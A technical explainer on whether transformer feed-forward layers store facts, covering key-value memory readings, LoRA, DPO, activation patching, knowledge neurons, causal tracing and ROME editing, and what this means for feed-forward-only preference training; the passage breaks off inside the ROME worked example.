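# Feed-forward layers as stores of facts in transformers, and whether training only those layers targets preferences

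## Transformer blocks, fine-tuning and preference training

Language models such as Llama and GPT are transformers, neural networks that take a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A transformer is a stack of near-identical blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Since 2020, researchers in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations explain its behaviour, have argued that the feed-forward layers hold much of a model's knowledge about the world, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), a survey of efficient fine-tuning methods, mentions in passing the common conjecture that these layers store factual knowledge.

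Developers also train models further so that their answers suit the preferences of a person or group. Some train only or mainly the feed-forward weights, and cite the research on facts as a reason. Even if facts are stored in the feed-forward layers, it is not obvious that this is a reason to train only those layers on preferences. A preference for short answers is different from a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, though a model might implement both in the same weights. Whether the reason holds depends on what attention and feed-forward layers compute, how many weights each has, and what preference training optimises.

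### Inside a block

Each token enters the model as a vector, its embedding, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. Every layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Leaving out a rescaling step before each layer, one block does this:

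$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{FF}(x').$$

After the last block, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Layers affect one another only through the residual stream, which is a running sum, so what one layer adds stays available to all later ones unless one of them cancels it.

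An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to compute a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much weight the first position gives the second. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head at "in" might give most weight to "Tower". The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix, $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". Elhage and colleagues stress that where the information comes from, which depends on the queries and keys, is separable from what the head carries over, which depends on the values and the output matrix.

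The feed-forward layer has no access to other positions. In the older form, which Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, analysed, it has two matrices with a non-linear function $f$ between them:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

The sum runs over the layer's hidden units. Unit $i$ has an input vector $k_i$, its key, and an output vector $v_i$, its value. If $f$ is the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then a unit with $x \cdot k_i = 3$ adds three times its value vector to the residual stream, while a unit with $x \cdot k_i = -2$ adds nothing. This is why the layer can be read as a key-value memory. The terms are confusing because attention also has keys and values, which are unrelated. The model computes those anew for each text, whereas the keys and values here are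 fixed weights.

Most current open models use a gated version with three matrices. Noam Shazeer proposed several such variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted the one with the name SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\right].$$

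SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit now has two input vectors, one row of the gate and one row of the up-projection, and its activation is the SiLU of its gate score times its up score. Its value vector is a column of the down-projection. The output is therefore still a weighted sum of value vectors, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues point out in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). With ReLU the weight on a value vector is never negative, but with a gate it can be. For example, a gate score of 3 and an up score of −2 give a weight of about −5.7, so the unit subtracts about 5.7 times its value vector from the residual stream.

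### How many weights each part holds

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 blocks, a residual stream of width 4,096, a feed-forward hidden width of 14,336, and 32 query heads that share 8 key and value heads (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each head has width 4,096 / 32 = 128, so the keys and the values each have a total width of 8 × 128 = 1,024.

| Matrix | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|
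| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Key | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| **Attention, total** | | **41,943,040** |
| Gate | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Up-projection | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Down-projection | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 |
| **Feed-forward, total** | | **176,160,768** |

The block has 218,103,808 weights in these matrices. Feed-forward-only training leaves 176,160,768 of them, or 80.8%, trainable. Across all 32 blocks, the feed-forward layers have 5.6 billion weights, around 70% of the whole model. Most of the weights outside the blocks are in the embedding and the final vocabulary matrix.

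The feed-forward share of a block's weights depends on the design. Geva and colleagues give the classic count for a model of width $d$ as $4d^2$ weights in attention and $8d^2$ in the feed-forward layer, a share of two-thirds. A Llama-3.1-8B block has $2.5d^2$ and $10.5d^2$, or about 81%, because shared key and value heads shrink attention and a third matrix enlarges the feed-forward layer. The small Llama-style models in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) fall in between, at 69% for the one with 360 million parameters and 75% for those with 1.3 and 3.1 billion. In all of these models, training only the feed-forward layers still trains most of each block, so any advantage over attention-only training may be due to the number of weights trained rather than their location.

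### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning the data are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and training adjusts the weights $\Phi$ to make each token of the answer more probable given the prompt and the answer so far:

$$\max_\Phi \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

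In full fine-tuning, $\Phi$ contains every weight in the model. Feed-forward-only training uses the same objective but updates only the feed-forward weights. The attention layers can still behave differently even though their weights are fixed. If an early feed-forward layer adds something different to the residual stream, every later attention head receives different input and may attend to different positions.

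Full fine-tuning is expensive. A rule of thumb in the survey by Li and colleagues, 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, puts an 8B model at about 128 GB. Most people who fine-tune open models therefore use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, a method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ and trains a correction to it:

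$$W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so that training begins from exactly the original model. A constant factor, $\alpha/r$, scales the correction. After training one can compute $W + BA$ once and store it as an ordinary matrix, and the adapted model then runs no slower than the original.

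A rank-16 correction to the down-projection above has (4,096 + 14,336) × 16 = 294,912 trainable parameters, compared with 58.7 million in the full matrix. Adapters also reduce the feed-forward layer's share of the trainable parameters, because an adapter's size grows with the sum of a matrix's dimensions rather than their product. In a Llama-3.1-8B block, rank-16 adapters on all seven matrices have 884,736 parameters in the feed-forward layer and 425,984 in attention. The feed-forward layer's share is therefore 67.5%, compared with 81% for the full matrices.

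Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the feed-forward layers, the opposite of the restriction considered here. They did this "both for simplicity and parameter-efficiency", not because of any view about where a model stores knowledge, and left the feed-forward case to future work. Li and colleagues note that later variants often let the user choose which matrices to adapt. A user can therefore base that choice on an argument about where facts are stored.

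### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning can adapt a model to a preference if someone writes or selects answers of the preferred kind. Collecting comparisons is often easier: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Each training example is then a triple of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

The older way to use such triples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes several stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers, then train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will pick, and finally train the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation is short. For a reward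 $r(x,y)$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Write $s(y)$ for the shift in an answer's log-probability, that is, its log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,s(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability that a person picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ to depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$, which would be very costly to compute, is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the language model alone:

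$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with trainable weights $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before DPO. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the triples.

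Suppose the prompt asks what inflation is, the preferred answer is in plain words and the rejected one is full of jargon. With $\beta = 0.1$ and invented log-probabilities:

| Model | log-probability of preferred answer | log-probability of rejected answer | Number inside σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, at the start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | −37 | −45 | 0.1 × (3 + 7) = 1 | 0.313 |
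| After training, outcome B | −43 | −51 | 0.1 × (−3 + 13) = 1 | 0.313 |

In outcome A, the plain answer has become more probable and the jargon answer less probable. In outcome B, both have become less probable, the plain one by a factor of about 20, but the loss is the same because it depends only on the gap between the answers relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model currently orders it. Here the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 once the number inside $\sigma$ reaches 1.

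The DPO loss does not specify which layers to train. The developer chooses the trainable weights $\theta$, which can be all the weights, the feed-forward matrices or a set of LoRA adapters, and the gradient determines how the change is distributed among them. DPO is also a mainstream method. Meta, for example, post-trained Llama 3 with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

### Activation patching

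To find out which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, researchers often copy an internal activation from one run into another and measure how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, explains this with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt twice, first unchanged and then with one activation, such as the output of one feed-forward layer at one position, replaced by the saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the saved activation carried enough information to change the answer.

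Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the direction of copying matters. Copying a good activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a good run tests whether the original activation is necessary. These tests can disagree. For example, if two heads do the same job, disrupting either one may change nothing because the other still does it. The choice of prompts also limits what patching can reveal. Both prompts above are English sentences that call for a city, so patching between them cannot reveal the parts of the model that handle English or determine that the answer should be a city.

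The two runs can also come from two models. To study DPO, Yang and colleagues took a pre-trained model, set the activations of chosen feed-forward units to their average values in the DPO-trained version, and measured how toxic the model's output was. Comparing the resulting change in toxicity with the change produced by DPO itself estimates how much of DPO's effect comes through those units.

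## The feed-forward layer read as a key-value memory

The older, ungated feed-forward layer adds $\sum_i m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the coefficient of hidden unit $i$. The sum follows from the matrix form $f(xK^\top)V$, because the entries of $xK^\top$ are the dot products $x \cdot k_i$, and multiplying the coefficients by $V$ adds up its rows, each weighted by its coefficient. Geva and colleagues call each pair of a key and its value a memory. Suppose the input is (2, 1), $f$ is ReLU and the layer has three hidden units:

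| Unit | Key | $x \cdot k_i$ | Coefficient | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 6) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | any vector | (0, 0) |

The output is (1, 6). The third value vector does not affect it, because that vector's coefficient is zero for this input. With the input (−2, 1), the coefficients would be 0, 1 and 2, so the first value vector would have no effect instead.

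An attention head also computes a weighted sum of value vectors, but it first applies a softmax to the dot products, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. A better match for one key therefore takes weight away from the others. For example, a softmax over 2, 1 and −2 gives weights of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. In the feed-forward layer, each coefficient depends only on the input and its own key, and doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to (2, 12). The feed-forward layer also differs in that its keys and values are fixed weights.

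The key-value reading is as old as the transformer. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace it to an appendix in one version of the 2017 paper that introduced the architecture. They also show that the algebra is not special to feed-forward layers. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding one product of two vectors per training input, so any matrix $W$ that it has trained from a starting point $W_0$ acts on a new input $x$ as

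$$Wx = W_0x + \sum_t (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t,$$

where $x_t$ is an input that the matrix received during training and $e_t$ is the correction that training made in response. This too is a key-value memory, with past inputs as keys and corrections as values, and it applies just as well to the query or output matrix of an attention head. The form alone therefore gives no reason to look for stored knowledge in the feed-forward layers rather than in attention. Irie and colleagues add that a matrix can be split into keys and values in more than one way. The feed-forward layer does have a natural split, because $f$ acts on each hidden unit separately, but only experiments can establish whether the individual units mean anything.

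### Texts that activate a key

Geva and colleagues used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters that other researchers had trained on WikiText-103, a corpus of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each feed-forward layer has 4,096 hidden units with ReLU, one per key, so the model has 65,536 keys. They drew ten keys at random from each layer. For each of these 160 keys, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training set (for "I love dogs", the prefixes are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing, one per key, then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes. They labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

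They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9. One key in layer 1 had its highest coefficients on prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to prefixes about television shows that shared little wording. A second test, on 1,600 keys, supported this: deleting the last token of a prefix changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but the effect of the last token was smaller in the upper layers.

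Requiring a pattern to appear in only three of 25 prefixes is a low threshold, and people are good at finding patterns. The 2020 annotation did not compare the keys with random directions, so it does not establish how many patterns a student would have found using random directions instead.

### From values to next tokens

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value vector by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final residual stream, and ranking the vocabulary by the resulting scores. If a unit works as a memory for text continuations, its value should give a high score to the token that follows the texts that activate its key. They therefore compared each value's top token with the token that followed the prefix that most strongly activated its key.

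In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the rate of agreement rose, but to at most 3.5% of the units in any layer. That is thousands of times the 0.0004% expected from guessing uniformly among the vocabulary's about 270,000 tokens, though always guessing "the" would also easily beat this weak baseline. The low rate in the early layers may partly reflect the method, which assumes that the output matrix can decode what every layer writes.

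Agreement was higher among the values with the most confident predictions. Of the 100 most confident, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 predicted the right next token for at least one of their key's top 50 prefixes. One value in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and 92% of its key's top prefixes continue with "part", as in "owing in large part".

A single unit rarely determines the layer's output, though. On 4,000 prefixes from text held out of training, between 10% and 50% of a layer's units had a non-zero coefficient, or roughly 400 to 2,000 units at once. In every layer, the top token of the summed output differed from the top token of every individual value vector in at least about 68% of cases. In an invented example, one active unit adds scores of 3, 0 and 2 to the tokens "Paris", "Rome" and "city", and another adds 0, 3 and 2. Their top tokens are "Paris" and "Rome", but the scores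 sum to 3, 3 and 4, so the layer's top token is "city". When a unit's top token did match the layer's, the target was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of".

The same kind of mixing happens when the layer adds its output to the residual stream. The stream's top token usually stays the same. When it changes, the new top token is mostly one that was top in neither the stream nor the feed-forward output. A layer's contribution is therefore closer to the combined effect of hundreds of units than to the retrieval of one stored entry.

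All of these experiments concern text patterns and next-token distributions. A unit that responds to "owing in large" and promotes "part" stores something about English phrasing, while one that responded to the Eiffel Tower and promoted "Paris" would store a fact. Geva and colleagues did not look for units that store facts, and they did not alter any weight or activation to see what changed. Later work on "knowledge neurons" and factual editing did that. Geva and colleagues also did not test anything like a preference for short answers or plain words.

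### Values that promote concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for groups of related tokens instead of exact next tokens. If $e_w$ is the output matrix's vector for token $w$, then adding $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream $x$ changes the token's probability, as one would compute it directly from the stream, to

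$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

The unit multiplies the token's weight by the second factor before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. With $e_w \cdot v_i = 0.5$ and a coefficient of 2, the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7. The value vector determines the ranking of tokens by $e_w \cdot v_i$, which is the same for every text. The coefficient depends on the text and sets how strongly the unit changes the tokens' weights.

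Annotators looked for concepts among the top 30 tokens of 280 value vectors, ten per layer from the WikiText-103 model and the 12-layer GPT-2. They were also given random vectors for comparison. In the WikiText-103 model, 55.1% of the top tokens belonged to a concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 it was 37% compared with 16%, so most of its top tokens fitted no concept. Annotators found some patterns in the random vectors, but more than twice as many tokens fitted a concept in the real ones. The ratio was larger for concepts based on meaning (24.9% compared with 4% in GPT-2). One GPT-2 vector, for example, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

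The 2020 paper suggested that feed-forward layers veto the residual stream's current top token. The follow-up found little evidence of this outside the last few layers. In a 24-layer GPT-2, tokens that rose to first place and stayed there were strongly promoted by at least one of the layer's ten most influential units, with an average maximum score of 8.5. Tokens that lost first place had an average score close to zero from these units, so they had mostly been overtaken by other tokens rather than pushed down.

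One experiment in the 2022 paper did change a model's behaviour. Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten GPT-2 value vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3 while the model generated text. On 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten vectors chosen with an automatic toxicity scorer reduced the share only to 52.7%.

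This result is closer to a preference than anything in the 2020 experiments. It shows that a few feed-forward units can shift the tone of a small model's output. But there was no matching intervention on attention heads, and making friendly words more likely would probably make the output less toxic wherever the toxicity came from. The intervention also didn't change any weights, so it is little evidence of where training would put such a shift.

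### Single units and sparse autoencoders

Many interpretability researchers have since turned from the model's own units to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction, or feature, has a single meaning. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the benchmarks made for SAEs to ordinary feed-forward units. In the benchmark's description test, GPT-4o writes a summary of the texts that activate a unit and then uses the summary to predict which new texts will activate it. The probe test measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect a given concept, such as sentiment, from a few units. Higher is better on both:

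| Model and layer | Test | Feed-forward units | SAE features | Units with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Description | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | Probe | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Description | 0.751 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | Probe | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.837 |

The SAEs score higher on descriptions, but keeping only the ten most active feed-forward units at each position raises the feed-forward scores to 0.772 and 0.807, which closes most of the gap. In Gemma-2-2B, units with random weights score almost as well as trained ones, so a good score is weak evidence that a unit represents something.

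Another part of the benchmark, which is close to a test of factual knowledge, measures whether changing selected units can alter one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without altering others, such as its continent. For both feed-forward units and SAE features, the other attributes nearly always stayed the same, but the intended one changed in at most about 1% of cases.

Ye and colleagues also ran a blind test in which one of them judged 50 random units and 50 random SAE features from Gemma-2-2B by the ten texts that activated each most strongly. The judge found no clear pattern in 36 of the units and 35 of the features. So "nearly as interpretable" is accurate, but most of both were hard to interpret in this sample. In 2020, by contrast, students found a pattern for every key. Possible reasons for the difference are that the judge looked for a clear pattern across the texts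 rather than one shared by three out of 25, that the model was much larger, and that it had a gated layer.

Another comparison used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the whole feed-forward layer from input to output. Of the layer's 9,216 value vectors, only 527 closely matched one of the transcoder's 16,384 directions (cosine similarity above 0.9), and 41% had no match above 0.3. Two ways of dividing the same layer can thus look about equally meaningful while sharing few pieces. Finding a readable unit shows what tends to activate it, but not that the model stores the corresponding knowledge only in that unit.

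### What gating changes

The 2020 and 2022 papers studied ungated layers. For the gated layers of most current models, *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) treats the gate vectors as keys and the up-projection as an extra multiplier, so a unit with gate vector $g_i$ and up vector $u_i$ has the coefficient $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$. Compare a ReLU unit whose key is (1, 0) with a gated unit whose gate vector is (1, 0) and whose up vector is (0, 1):

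| Input | Coefficient of the ReLU unit | Coefficient of the gated unit |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1.76 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1.76 |
| (−2, 1) | 0 | −0.24 |
| (−2, −1) | 0 | 0.24 |

SiLU is close to zero for clearly negative scores, so the gate mostly determines whether a unit is active. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) describes the gate the same way. When a unit is active, the sign of the up-projection determines whether it adds or subtracts its value vector.

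A gated unit can therefore have opposite effects in different texts, so listing the tokens that its value vector promotes does not fully describe what it does. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a unit near the end of OLMo-7B that raises the probability of "when" if its coefficient is negative and lowers it if positive.

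Across 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Gerstner and Schütze found that the gate and up vectors of most units are close to orthogonal. Both vectors often still detect the same concept, because two orthogonal vectors can each be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but each has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). In the table, the gated unit has a large positive coefficient only when both entries of the input are positive, which is a quarter of the plane, while the ReLU unit responds to half of it. Gerstner and Schütze call the use of both vectors to detect one concept double checking, and argue that it makes detection more precise.

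Gerstner and Schütze also compared what units read with what they write. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all units, and up to half in layers 7 to 11, write a vector similar to one of the two they read. In the early and middle layers, most of these strengthen the direction they detect or add something related to it, as a unit might add "Dublin" to a representation of "Ireland". They suspect that this is an early step in recalling facts, but they inferred it from the weights and had not yet tested it by removing the units. They found units that weaken the direction they detect mostly in the late layers of gated models, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 had found such units mostly in early layers. Results from the ungated models of 2020 and 2022 may therefore not apply to the same layers of Llama or Qwen.

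### Units that serve several patterns

Gating makes units more selective, but it does not limit each unit to a single concept. In the 2020 annotations, one key in layer 5 responded to sentences about players who "press" a button and to sentences about the gaming press. This happens partly because a ReLU unit responds to every input whose dot product with its key is positive, however different those inputs are otherwise. Another reason is superposition, which Gerstner and Schütze mention when discussing their harder cases. There are many more concepts than dimensions, so a model cannot give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. A concept may then correspond to a combination of units, and each unit takes part in many combinations.

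The first two units of the worked example show the effect. Let pattern A give the input (1, 0), pattern B the input (0, 1) and pattern C the input (1, 1). The outputs are (0, 3), (1, 0) and (1, 3). The layer can produce three different outputs with only two units because C activates both. But if training changes the first value vector from (0, 3) to (0, 5) to alter the output for A, the output for C also changes, from (1, 3) to (1, 5). If A were a question about the Eiffel Tower and C a request for a short answer, training on either one would affect the other unless changes elsewhere offset the effect.

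## Evidence that feed-forward weights hold facts

The 2020 and 2022 studies did not test whether feed-forward units hold facts about the world. To test this, researchers have to pick a particular factual association, change something in the feed-forward layers and see whether the model's answer changes. They have run such tests since 2021 on single units, the outputs of whole layers and the weights themselves.

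### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units behind individual facts in BERT-base, a 12-block model with about 110 million parameters. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, so a prompt for Ireland's capital is "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. Each block has 3,072 feed-forward units, which makes 36,864 in total. Dai and colleagues gave each unit a score at the position of the blank. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the right answer when the unit's activation is $w$, and let $\bar w$ be its normal activation on this prompt. The score is

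$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score is therefore how much the answer's probability rises when the unit goes from zero to its normal activation. If the answer has probability 0.30 normally and 0.24 with the unit at zero, the score is 0.06. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with gradients at 20 points.

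A unit can also score highly because it responds to the wording, for instance to the word "capital". To filter out such units, Dai and colleagues used almost nine wordings per fact on average. They selected the units with more than 20% of the highest score for each wording, then kept only those that most wordings had in common. Across 27,738 facts in 34 relations, about four units per fact remained, but this number largely reflects the filter, which they adjusted for each relation until between two and five units were left. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 units on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations.

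When Dai and colleagues set a fact's units to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the units' activations, it rose by 31%. When they chose units by how active they were instead, the changes were −1.5% and −1.3%. So the method finds units that matter. But a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.50 only to about 0.36, which suggests that much of the support for the answer lies outside those units.

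Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of the selected units and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, and in none when they edited random units.

Dai and colleagues searched only feed-forward units because of the 2020 key-value paper. They did not score attention heads, so their results show that some feed-forward units affect factual answers, but not whether attention matters as much. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends their method to models that process images as well as text.

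### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, compared feed-forward and attention layers directly, at every token position. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. Causal tracing, their method, is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run comes from adding noise to the prompt instead of using a second prompt. It takes three runs:

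1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one clean activation at one layer and position and lets the model compute everything after it. The recovery in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that activation matters.

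Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a loss of about 18.6 percentage points by their calculation. These are the largest average recoveries:

| Restored activation | Position | Recovery in points | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer (around layer 15) | Last subject token | 8.7 | 47% |
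| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers (around layer 17) | Last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers (around layer 32) | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

The new result was that the middle feed-forward layers are important at the last subject token, the first position where the model has read the whole name. Restoring a single feed-forward layer's output had almost no effect, so the table shows the effect of restoring ten layers at a time. The traces therefore suggest that several neighboring layers each contribute a little, and they give no evidence that any single layer stores a given fact.

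Meng and colleagues also restored the clean residual stream at the subject while holding the later feed-forward outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no comparable difference. A clean early representation of the subject thus helps only if the middle feed-forward layers can process it.

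Attention at the end of the prompt recovers slightly more than the feed-forward layers do at the subject. Meng and colleagues interpret this to mean that the feed-forward layers retrieve the model's information about the Space Needle, and attention later copies it to the position where the model produces its answer. The recovery alone does not establish this, because an attention head that turned "Needle" into "Seattle" with its own weights would produce the same result.

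The pattern was similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In both, attention in the first few layers also mattered at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may hold more of the facts in these models. The decisive token also varies. In a prompt about the maker of "Windows Media Player", the model depended on "Windows" rather than "Player".

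### ROME

Causal tracing intervenes on activations. To test whether the weights store the fact, Meng and colleagues changed the down-projection of one middle layer so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. They called the method ROME, for rank-one model editing.

Let $k$ be the vector of all the hidden units' activations at one position, and let $W$ be the down-projection, so the layer's output is $Wk$. In ROME, $k$ is the key and $Wk$ is the value. In the 2020 paper, by contrast, each hidden unit had its own key and value.

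The derivation treats $W$ as a linear memory. Suppose that pretraining has fitted $W$ to many pairs of keys and values, which form the columns of two matrices $K$ and $V$. If $W$ minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$, then setting the derivative to zero gives

$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while mapping a chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$, the condition becomes

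$$\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$, which nobody knows, and leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, $\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top$. Multiplying this by $k_*$ and setting the result equal to $v_*$ determines $\Lambda$, so that

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

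The added matrix is a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA correction, but its values come from a formula instead of training.

Take two hidden units, let $C$ and $W$ both be the identity matrix, and let $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The old output for $k_*$ is $(1, 0)$, so $v_* - Wk_* = (-1, 1)$, and the denominator is 1. The edit gives

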